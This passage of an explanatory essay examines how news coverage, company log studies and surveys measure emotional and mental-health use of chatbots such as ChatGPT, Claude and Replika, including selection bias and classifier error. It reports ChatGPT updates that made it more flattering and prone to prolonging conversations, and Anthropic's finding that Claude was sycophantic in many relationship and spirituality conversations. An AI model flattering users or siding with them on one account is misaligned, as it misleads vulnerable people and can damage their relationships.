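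Several of the percentages are less reliable than they look because they count articles rather than cases. The abstract presents the 35 suicide deaths as a share of 61 "cases", but 61 is the number of articles. The review contains only 36 cases, and a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. This could considerably distort the age figures. Of the articles that gave an age, 21 were about minors and 36 about adults, so minors made up 37 percent. If minors averaged 3.2 articles each and adults 1.6, as in the Italian newspapers, the articles would represent about 7 minors and 22 or 23 adults, and the minors' share would fall to about 23 percent. Chung and colleagues published their dataset, so it should be possible to redo the counts by case.

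The figure for lawsuits, 42 out of 45 (93 percent), leaves out 26 articles for which the coders recorded nothing. If they left the entry blank when an article didn't mention a lawsuit, the true share would be 42 out of 71 (59 percent), which is still high.

The search also could not have found good outcomes, because all its outcome terms named a harm or a crisis and an article qualified only if someone had deteriorated. The review is therefore evidence about which harms reach the news, but not about whether journalists prefer to cover tragedies over rescues. They probably do, but showing that would require a search for both.

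Although the review's search went back to 2022, all 71 articles date from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, possibly because Google News tends to rank recent articles higher. The review therefore missed the first reports of the Setzer and Raine lawsuits. It may also overstate the share of stories that usually come from lawsuits, because seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI at once in November 2025, during the four months it covered.

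ChatGPT accounts for 72 percent of the articles and, according to PolitiFact, about 71 percent of all generative AI traffic. Its share of the coverage could therefore reflect how widely it is used, without it being unusually dangerous or reporters singling it out. Traffic is an imperfect comparison because it includes people who use chatbots only for practical tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

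The reviewers do not claim to have measured risk. Hudon writes in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that the numbers "reflect what gets reported" and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

### How the same news can come from different worlds

A short formula shows how far selection can distort the picture. The tragic share of stories depends on how many people the chatbot harmed and helped, and on the chance that each kind of case gets covered:

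tragic share = (harmed × chance of coverage) ÷ (harmed × chance of coverage + helped × chance of coverage)

A case of severe harm can be much more likely to reach the news than a case of great benefit. Suppose that a chatbot severely harms 100 people. Relatives find the chat log in 50 of these cases, link it to the harm in 40, and go public in 20. Editors run all 20 stories, so the chance of coverage is 1 in 5. Suppose also that the chatbot greatly helps 1,000,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of appearing in the news. That gives one story on average. About 95 percent of the stories (20 of 21) would then be about harm, although the chatbot helped 10,000 people for every one it harmed.

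These numbers are invented, and the example is not meant as a defence of chatbots. If the chatbot had instead harmed 10,000 people, each with a 1 in 500 chance of coverage, there would again be 20 tragic stories and one good one. A reader could not tell the two cases apart, even though the second involves a hundred times as much harm. A sudden rise in tragic stories would not necessarily mean that harm had increased, either. If families started checking chatbot logs twice as often, the 20 stories would become 40 without anyone else coming to harm.

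### How good stories get through

A rescue is hard to report because nothing visible happens. If a man decides against suicide after talking to a chatbot and goes to bed, there is no police report, and nobody searches his phone. He may be the only person who knows. For the news to cover it, he has to tell a reporter that he nearly killed himself, and a lawyer has no financial reason to help him because he has no damages to claim.

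Some positive stories reach the news because a company promotes them. A company that publishes testimonials can choose its most grateful customers and has no reason to look for disappointed ones. Others reach the news because they are unusual. Hill began 2025 with the article about the woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, a story that would appeal to an editor whether or not the romance did her any good. Small benefits, such as feeling a little calmer after complaining to a chatbot about a boss, would interest almost nobody, even if a thousand people had experienced them.

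User communities are another source, with their own selection effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. People who had grown bored with Replika were unlikely to be there, and anyone who had died could not post. Contented users also have little reason to describe what a chatbot does for them until a company threatens to change it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, some users likewise felt they had lost a friend. The same post can be evidence of comfort or of emotional reliance, so a reporter has to choose which to emphasise.

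### Harm that never becomes a story

The selection process that makes tragedies a large share of the news also keeps many of them out of it. Some users delete their conversations, and some families never look for them or decide to tell no one. Outsiders also could not rely on OpenAI to notice these cases. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators in early 2025 were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

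News stories are especially likely to leave out less severe harm. In the same article, the New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Deaths were thus about 6 percent of these crises, whereas suicide deaths alone accounted for 57 percent of the coded articles in the JMIR review. The two sets differ in their dates and definitions, and the newspaper's list is far from a random sample. Still, we would expect a gap of about this size if most people who survive a crisis never get an article of their own.

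Clinicians see some of the missing cases, but confidentiality prevents them from identifying their patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described chatbot-related experiences to the New York Times, and that these were overwhelmingly negative. This group is also selected, because a therapist with an alarming patient has more reason to answer a reporter than one whose patients use chatbots without trouble. Psychiatric researchers have had little to work with beyond accounts like these. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis, acknowledges that current understanding rests largely on media reports and individual case reports, and that the scale of the problem is unclear.

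Where people live also affects whether their cases reach the news. In the JMIR review, 51 of the 71 articles concerned events in the United States. The Lebanese family were the first plaintiffs from the Middle East in the San Francisco proceeding. People use ChatGPT all over the world, but a family in Cairo or Manila is less likely to know an American product liability lawyer. The review also covered only articles in English and French, so it would have missed any in Arabic or Tagalog.

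### How coverage affects later cases

News about suicide can contribute to further suicides. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British helpline charity Samaritans, cites a research summary in which coverage of celebrity suicides was associated with a 13 percent rise in suicides over the next one to two months. Deaths by the method used rose by 30 percent when the media had named it. Any one chatbot story probably has a smaller effect, because the teenagers in the lawsuits are not celebrities, but young people are more susceptible to imitation than adults.

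The evidence on ordinary coverage is weaker. Australian Rotary Health's *Media Reporting of Suicide* summarises a project that linked more than 4,000 media items to local suicide figures and found that about a third were associated with an increase. Suicide numbers go up and down anyway, so some items would precede an increase by chance. Increases were associated with television broadcasts and with multiple reports on suicide, which is stronger evidence because we would expect that pattern if exposure mattered.

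News stories about chatbots often go against Samaritans' guidance on reporting suicide. The charity advises reporters not to quote suicide notes or similar messages, not to suggest a single cause and not to give a young person's death undue prominence. A dead teenager's last messages to a chatbot are much like a suicide note, and the stories very often present the chatbot as the single cause. Only 18 of the 71 articles in the JMIR review included crisis resources. It is hard to expose a failed safeguard without showing what the chatbot wrote, but reporters could leave out the method and print a helpline number. Samaritans also point to evidence that stories about people who seek help and come through a crisis can protect readers. If so, the scarcity of such stories may also do some harm.

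Imitation also complicates the counting. Suppose a depressed student reads about a chatbot death, discusses the article with her own chatbot and then kills herself. Her chat log would look like more evidence against chatbots, although the article may have contributed as much as the software did. Publicity also makes people look for logs they would previously have ignored. So more reports after a famous case could mean that chatbots are doing more harm, that readers are imitating what they read, or that families are finding more of the cases that were already occurring.

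Dates can help distinguish between these explanations. Hill and Sam Altman both received puzzling emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT in March 2025, months before Raine's parents sued, so publicity around the lawsuit cannot explain those emails. A change in the product might, because OpenAI had been releasing updates that made ChatGPT more flattering and more likely to prolong conversations. But a chatbot that tells people to announce their discoveries to the world also makes delusions easier to notice. The updates may have caused more delusions or led more deluded people to write to journalists and chief executives.

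## Counting emotional conversations in company logs

A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations of nearly everyone who uses it, including the millions who never sued, contacted a reporter or came to harm. Anyone counting emotional conversations in these logs can therefore compare the count with a total, which news stories lack.

The newest count comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee leaked to the New York Times, which reported the figures on 29 November 2026. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of those concern relationships or other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures. Roughly 7 percent of all ChatGPT conversations would then seek advice about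 interpersonal problems.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published a much lower count in April. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of 1 million conversations and found that in about 6 percent, users wanted to know what to do in their own lives. Relationships were the topic in 12 percent of those conversations, or about 0.7 percent of the full sample, a tenth of the share in the OpenAI document.

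Part of the gap is probably real, because people use Claude more for work. Anthropic (2026) put personal use at around 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, whereas about 68 percent of messages to consumer ChatGPT in September were unrelated to work. This difference is too small to explain a tenfold gap, so the companies must also have counted different things. OpenAI has not published the method behind its 15 percent figure.

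### Counting without reading

OpenAI publishes its official counts through a programme called Signals, which it last updated in October 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method. Each month the company samples 1 million messages from consumer accounts. A language model follows written instructions to give each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics such as writing, technical help and self-expression. The company publishes only totals. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it withholds any total of 100 messages or fewer and adds a little random noise to the rest, so that nobody can identify an individual.

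Someone still has to check the model's labels, which is awkward for a company that has promised not to read private chats. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number by hand, using conversations that users had shared by pressing the feedback button. This is a reasonable compromise, but people press that button because a reply pleased or annoyed them, and their conversations may not resemble what someone types alone late at night. The promise also covers only the statistical work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team at OpenAI that reads disturbing chats for other purposes.

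Privacy rules also limit whose messages enter the sample. OpenAI excludes users who gave their age as under 18, opted out of sharing their data for training, or deleted their accounts. The sample would therefore miss a 16-year-old like Adam Raine if he had given his real age, or a woman who deleted her account after a frightening month. People with something painful to discuss may also be more likely to opt out, in which case the sample would understate emotional use.

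When OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to 1 million, it also recalculated the earlier months. In the old series, messages unrelated to work passed 70 percent in June 2025. In the new series, they rose from 48.4 percent in July 2024 to 67.8 percent in September 2026. Comparing the old figure for June 2025 with the new figure for September 2026 would suggest that non-work use fell, although the new series shows a large increase.

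### OpenAI's study of voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind the joint OpenAI and MIT Media Lab summary, is the most detailed log study of emotional use. Its 25 classifiers each use a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. The narrower ones run only if a related broad classifier has found something.

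Accounts of the study give its size as 3 million, 4 million or nearly 40 million. The paper reports roughly 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations, about twelve per conversation. The "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in the joint summary are probably these classifications, rounded up and misleadingly called interactions. The figure of 4 million conversations does not match the paper, so 3 million is the better figure.

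Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud and it answers in a synthetic voice, so these conversations were not a representative sample of ChatGPT use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the thousand people sending the most voice messages. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. The cues are therefore probably even rarer in typed conversations than in the main study's. This supports the finding that the vast majority of conversations contain no emotional cues, at least in English, the only language the classifiers covered.

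The results look different when counted by user. Phang and colleagues measured how often each cue appeared in the conversations of about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users rarely showed most of the cues, often in less than 1 percent of their conversations. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

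An overall share can hide a group like this, just as an average effect can. If 20 of 1,000 equally active users had emotional conversations in 60 percent of their chats and the other 980 never did, such conversations would make up only 1.2 percent of the total.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users who had been active on at least 14 days. For most of them, emotional cues stayed level or declined over time, but for a small group they increased. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot had drawn these people in or something had happened in their lives, such as a divorce.

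In mid-November 2024 the researchers added a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, although power users were slightly more likely to. The results exclude people who ignored the pop-up or used only the phone app, where voice mode had first been available. The survey was more useful as a check on the classifiers. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional cues, so the classifiers were detecting something the users themselves recognised.

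### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic published its own study of emotional use in June 2025. It defined emotional conversations by their purpose, as personal exchanges in which people sought coaching, counselling, companionship, role-play or relationship advice from Claude. This definition is closer to what most people mean by emotional use than a search for affectionate language is. The researchers randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude and classified 2.9 percent, about 130,000, as emotional. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of the sample.

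With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the estimate. The 95% confidence interval extends less than 0.02 percentage points either side of 2.9 percent. Misclassification could matter far more. If the model wrongly labelled one in a hundred of the non-emotional conversations as emotional, those errors would account for almost one percentage point of the 2.9 percent, or about a third of the apparent emotional use.

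The 2.9 percent from 2025 and the 6 percent from 2026 were counted differently, so they don't show that emotional use of Claude doubled. The later study counted requests for personal guidance, of which 26 percent were about careers and 11 percent about money. It also kept only one conversation per user, which reduced the sample from 1 million to about 639,000. In the 2025 study, a man who asked Claude about his marriage every night could be counted many times.

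The low figure for companionship also comes from Claude, a product that few people would choose for that purpose. Replika's customers pay for a companion, while many of Claude's want help with code. Claude's figure therefore probably understates the general demand for chatbot companionship.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so even tiny percentages represented many people.

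| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would double-count anyone who is both suicidal and strongly attached to ChatGPT. The two suicide percentages also use slightly different criteria. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

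These figures show that ChatGPT regularly talks to people in danger, so the quality of its replies to them matters even if such conversations are a tiny share of the total. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people are suicidal or psychotic in any population of this size, and many would have been so without a chatbot. OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

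### Messages, conversations and people

The published shares range from well under 1 percent to 15 percent, so a writer can find a figure that makes emotional use look either common or negligible.

| Chatbot and year | What was counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2026 (leaked) | Seeking life advice | Conversations | About 15% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Expressing something without a request | Messages | 11% |
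| Claude, 2026 | Asking what to do in one's own life | Conversations, one per user | About 6% |
| Claude, 2025 | Emotional conversations | Conversations | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Games and role-play | Messages | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |

The 11 percent comes from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* (2025) reports the 1.9 and 0.4 percent from the same research. All three are shares of ChatGPT messages in the same period, so they differ only because their categories differ. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines an "expressing" message as one in which the user shares views or feelings but wants neither information nor action. The 11 percent therefore includes a message telling ChatGPT that a film was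 dreadful but excludes one from a woman asking whether to leave her husband, which is classed as "asking".

The share of chatbot use that counts as emotional also depends on whether researchers count messages or conversations. Someone might discuss a recipe for ten messages, mention in the eleventh that she is cooking for one since her husband died, and return to the recipe in the twelfth. Researchers could count this as one emotional message in twelve or as one emotional conversation. Both methods are defensible, but counting conversations gives a much higher figure.

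Estimating how many users have emotional conversations from the share of such conversations requires information that companies rarely publish. Suppose that everyone has 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month and that 6 percent of all conversations seek personal guidance. If some users seek guidance in every conversation and the rest never do, then 6 percent of users seek it that month. If instead every conversation has an independent 6 percent chance of being about guidance, 71 percent of users will seek it at least once. Survey researchers avoid this problem by asking people directly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 10 percent of American adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is compatible with such conversations being a small share of the total.

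Time has a similar effect. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent for suicidal planning covers a single week. If the same people show these signs every week, the share over a year is still 0.15 percent. If completely different people show them each week, it is 52 times as high, or 7.8 percent. More generally, for a stable group of users:

share of users over a year = 7.8% ÷ average number of weeks in which an affected user shows signs

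If the average affected user shows signs in four weeks of the year, about 2 percent of users are affected at some point. At 800 million users, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million people, if the same users show signs every week, to 62 million, if each shows signs in only one week. A small group in lasting trouble might need sustained care, while a good reply and a helpline number might be enough for a much larger group having a bad week. OpenAI could settle the matter by counting the distinct accounts its system flags over a year, without anyone reading the conversations.

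### Why rare signs produce many false alarms

A classifier can miss a person who is in trouble or flag someone who is fine, such as a novelist writing a deathbed scene. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. When real cases are rare, even a classifier with excellent specificity produces a lot of false alarms, because it checks so many more people who are fine. OpenAI raises this problem in a footnote to its estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

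Suppose that 0.07 percent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. Among 1 million users:

- 700 really show signs, and the classifier catches 630 of them.
- 999,300 do not, and the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

The classifier flags about 1,630 people, 39 percent of them correctly. A company that reported the flagged share would give a rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true rate.

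We can also work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. Suppose that OpenAI's 0.07 percent is the share of users its system flagged. The system's specificity must then be higher than 99.9 percent, since at that level false alarms alone would come to about 0.1 percent. If specificity was 99.95 percent and sensitivity 90 percent, the true rate would be about 0.02 percent, or fewer than 200,000 of 800 million weekly users. If the system instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.14 percent, or more than a million users. In its announcement, OpenAI does not give the system's error rates or explain whether it corrected its estimates for them.

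Clinicians could estimate the number of false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations, but finding the missed cases is much harder. In the example above, only 70 remain among more than 998,000 unflagged users, so a clinician would have to check about 14,000 of those users, on average, to find one. Classifier error is therefore manageable when counting something common, such as relationship advice, but can make a count of something rare, such as psychosis, unreliable.

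A classifier that checks messages one at a time is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, the chance of a false alarm is 0.5 percent for a five-message conversation and 18 percent for a 200-message one. Heavy users would look more troubled than light users even if they were not. Phang and colleagues point out this bias in their own method. For the ChatGPT logs, they had the model assess each conversation as a whole, which largely avoids the problem but could make the model more likely to miss one desperate sentence in a long chat.

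Even a perfect classifier would miss someone who hides his plans from ChatGPT as well as from his family.

### What happens after the conversation

Anthropic's 2025 study also found that users' messages generally became more positive in tone over the course of emotional conversations. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that Claude does not usually make people feel worse while they are talking to it. But a more positive tone at the end of a chat does not show that Claude improved the person's wellbeing. People often start such conversations when they feel worst, and most bad moods lift somewhat within an hour whatever people do. Many users also say thank you before they leave, which can make their last messages sound more positive.

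A user may also cheer up because the chatbot told her what she wanted to hear. The Californian who believed that ChatGPT was Jesus, for example, may well have sounded happier just after it told him that it would soon appear in person. In the 2026 study, Anthropic used a model to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of all guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. In some of them, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Someone who ends a conversation sure that her sister is to blame may feel much better that evening but get along worse with her sister later.

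Logs contain almost nothing about what users do next. When someone who wrote every night stops, they may have recovered, switched to Gemini or died, and the log looks the same in each case. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In its 2026 sample, 22 percent of people mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals. The others may have done so without mentioning it.

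Researchers also can't tell from logs whether longer use makes people more attached to ChatGPT or whether attached people use it longer. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial alongside the log study.

The largest gap in these counts is companion chatbots, since all the data come from ChatGPT and Claude. The companies behind Replika and Character.AI publish nothing comparable, although their products are meant mainly for emotional use. The finding that emotional use is rare therefore applies to conversations on two general-purpose chatbots, and nobody outside the companion companies knows how including theirs would change the overall figure.

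### The companies' interest in the answer

OpenAI is defending itself in court against families who blame ChatGPT for deaths, and a finding that emotional use is rare helps its public case. The company is fairly open about wanting its data to counter stories, and introduced Signals partly as a remedy for public debate "driven by isolated anecdotes" (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI also now sells advertising in ChatGPT, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that a shift towards personal use could help that business. OpenAI might therefore prefer to emphasise personal use to advertisers and play it down in court.

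The companies have published some findings that were clearly against their interest. OpenAI chose to announce figures from which reporters immediately calculated that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic reported that its own product was sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations. These admissions make fabrication unlikely. The greater risk is in what the companies choose to define, measure and release. OpenAI's published research included the 1.9 percent figure for relationships and personal reflection, but the 15 percent figure for life advice became public only because an employee leaked it. Both may be correct under their own definitions, but for more than a year the public had only the smaller one.

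When OpenAI announced its October 2025 estimates, it also said that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The company had defined a satisfactory reply and estimated the reduction itself. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated. Still, the clinicians' result is more trustworthy, even though OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

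The Washington Post made a partial check from outside the companies. It analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shareable links, and about 10 percent appeared to involve emotions, role-play or a search for social contact, according to Slashdot. That is several times Anthropic's 2.9 percent, but people choose which conversations to share. They may share the funny or touching ones and keep the worst private, so it is hard to tell whether the sample overstates or understates emotional use. The newspaper also had an interest in a striking result. It wrote that users were "overwhelmingly" turning to ChatGPT for advice and companionship, although by its own count about nine in ten conversations were neither emotional nor social.

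For now, it is reasonable to believe the companies' broad finding that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots are not emotional. Two competitors reached it using different methods, and even by the leaked figure, 85 percent of conversations do not seek life advice. The companies' estimates of rare crises deserve much less confidence, because small classification errors could change them severalfold and nobody outside OpenAI can check. An independent auditor with access to the logs could measure those errors without publishing anyone's messages.

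## What surveys and follow-up studies find among users

Surveys can cover people and products that are missing from the published logs, including teenagers and the customers of Replika and Character.AI. Researchers can also ask people how lonely or depressed they are, and ask again a year later. But the answers depend on what people remember, what they will admit and how they understand the question. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review in which published estimates of emotional use ranged from 3 to 70 percent of AI users.

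### Why the prevalence figures differ

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults alongside a randomized trial and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* specifies that this use was within the past year and that the sample matched the census. Only 8 percent used AI this way every week, and 4 percent every day.

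Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. This figure is similar to the British one but not directly comparable, because it is a share of AI users rather than of all adults. If half of adults used generative AI, a third of users would be only a sixth of adults.

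Estimates vary far more across surveys of teenagers. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7 percent of 24,132 students in England had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* found that 25 percent of nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales had used AI chatbots for such support in the past year.

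| Survey | People surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% in the past year |
| Hadar Shoval and colleagues | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13 to 17, England and Wales | Mental health support from AI chatbots | 25% in the past year |
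| Okechukwu and colleagues | Mostly ages 11 to 18, England | Mental health support from general-purpose chatbots | 2.7% in the past year |

Age explains little of the ninefold gap between the two surveys of teenagers. Students in the survey with the lower figure were 14 on average, and some were 11 or 12. Even if half of them had been 11 or 12 and none of that half had used a chatbot for support, the share among the rest would rise only to 5.4 percent.

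Missing answers can't explain it either. Dolan reports that 32,102 eligible students began the survey and nearly 8,000 stopped before the questions about support. The true figure would be 25 percent only if about 92 percent of those who stopped had used a chatbot for support.

The two surveys probably differ most in what their respondents counted as support. The students in the survey with the lower figure filled in a questionnaire at school and picked from a list of sources of help that ranged from websites to clinical services. In an earlier wave of that survey, in 2023, 27 percent had received mental health support of any kind in the past year, mostly from friends and family. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 53 percent of teenagers said they had used mental health support online, a figure that leaves out every other kind of support. They seem to have had a much broader idea of support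 even before anyone asked about chatbots. A girl who asks ChatGPT why she feels sick before exams might report using it for support in one survey but not the other.

The schools were also mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the students answered between February and May 2025, when the habit was less common than it is now. Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026) reports that the share of young people in the United States who used chatbots for advice when they were sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13 percent in early 2025 to 19 percent by November.

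Survey figures for adults also vary with the wording of the question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists two surveys of American adults, in which 16 percent had used AI for social companionship and 24 percent had used chatbots for mental health. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice was 10 percent. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sleep better could count towards the 24 percent without having used it for companionship.

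People may also treat a chatbot as a companion without naming companionship as their main reason for using it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that only 11.8 percent of Character.AI users named companionship as their main reason, but 46.8 percent of the others described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship. A questionnaire that allows only one main reason would therefore miss most users who see the chatbot as a companion.

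Some survey questions don't measure individual use. Among American teenagers, 42 percent said that they *or someone they knew* had an AI companion in the past year. If only 5 percent of teenagers had one, and each respondent answered for themselves and ten friends, about 43 percent would say yes.

Estimates of use also vary greatly with the time period a survey covers. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2 percent of respondents had used an AI companion at least once, but nearly a third of them had used one only once or twice. About 9 percent of the whole sample used one at least weekly, close to the 8 percent that Kirk and colleagues found with a different question. Estimates of regular use may therefore be more consistent across surveys than estimates of how many people have ever tried an AI companion.

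### How a third of users can produce 3 percent of conversations

These figures can be consistent with the company logs, in which Anthropic classified only 2.9 percent of Claude conversations as emotional, because surveys measure the share of people and the logs measure the share of conversations. Suppose 300 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of those people each have 9 conversations that are emotional. A survey would find that a third of users had used the chatbot emotionally, but only 900 of the 30,000 conversations, or 3 percent, would be emotional.

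The same two figures could also describe a population in which use is much more uneven. If 90 of the 100 emotional users had one such conversation each and the other ten had 81 each, the total would still be 900. The British results suggest that use is uneven, since only about a quarter of those who had used AI emotionally in the past year did so every week. The 33 percent includes both people who once asked ChatGPT how to comfort a grieving friend and people who talk to it every night.

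### What users say about the benefits

Most young people who use chatbots for support seem to find it helpful, but the size of that majority depends on which answers a survey offers. Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* reports that 92.7 percent of American users aged 12 to 21 found the advice somewhat or very helpful. In Okechukwu and colleagues' survey, students in England could rate the support as helpful, unhelpful or neither. Of the 580 who gave a rating, 55.9 percent chose helpful and 12.8 percent chose unhelpful. Someone with a lukewarm opinion might choose "somewhat helpful" in the American survey and "neither" in the English one.

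In another American survey, however, about half of the young people who used AI for mental health support were neutral to negative about it, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). Those who used it instead of professional care were especially dissatisfied. They may have had worse problems than people who also saw a therapist, or they may have asked more of the chatbot.

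Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) reported the most dramatic benefit. They surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3 percent, or some 30 people, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their survey is more informative than a handful of news testimonials because the researchers knew how many users they had asked.

The 3 percent is a share of all the students, but Replika could have stopped suicidal thoughts only in those who had them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites an American survey in which 20.4 percent of high school students had considered attempting suicide. If the Replika users were similar, about 200 of them had considered it, and the 30 would be roughly 15 percent of those. That would be a large benefit if Replika caused it.

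But the survey had no comparison group of equally suicidal students who didn't use Replika, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. Estimating the net effect would also require counting students whose suicidal thoughts began or worsened while using Replika.

The survey of students who used Replika is subject to survivor bias, which arises when researchers study only the people who remain. Students who had died could not answer, and those who had left Replika because it upset them were harder to reach. The bias can be large even when nobody dies. Suppose that 1,000 people try a chatbot. Half of them stop, 400 because they find it useless and 100 because it makes them feel worse. Of the 500 who continue, 450 say it helps. A survey of current users would find that 90 percent report a benefit, although only 45 percent of everyone who tried the chatbot did.

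Many studies exclude, by design, people who quit early. The Character.AI follow-up study described below, for example, accepted only people who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. About a year later, a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using the app, and the heaviest users at the start were the most likely to have continued.

It is also hard to tell how much chatbots helped the English students, because 92.1 percent of those who had used one for support had also received help from elsewhere, and 46.1 percent had used formal health or social care services. If a boy talks to his mother, a school counsellor and ChatGPT in the same month and feels better, he may not know which of them helped. Nearly two thirds of these chatbot users still wanted more support, so even those who liked the chatbot often didn't find it sufficient.

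Users' own reports of distress are as selective as news stories. AISI studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI during service outages. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping. Their posts are good evidence that some users become strongly attached to the product, but people who weren't upset had no reason to post.

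### Why unhappy people may use chatbots more

Surveys repeatedly find more distress among people who use chatbots for emotional support. In Hadar Shoval's study, almost half of the AI users with severe psychological distress turned to AI for help, compared with nearly a third of AI users overall. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on chatbots. Okechukwu and colleagues found that use was concentrated among more vulnerable teenagers when they considered depression, anxiety, loneliness, bullying and other characteristics together.

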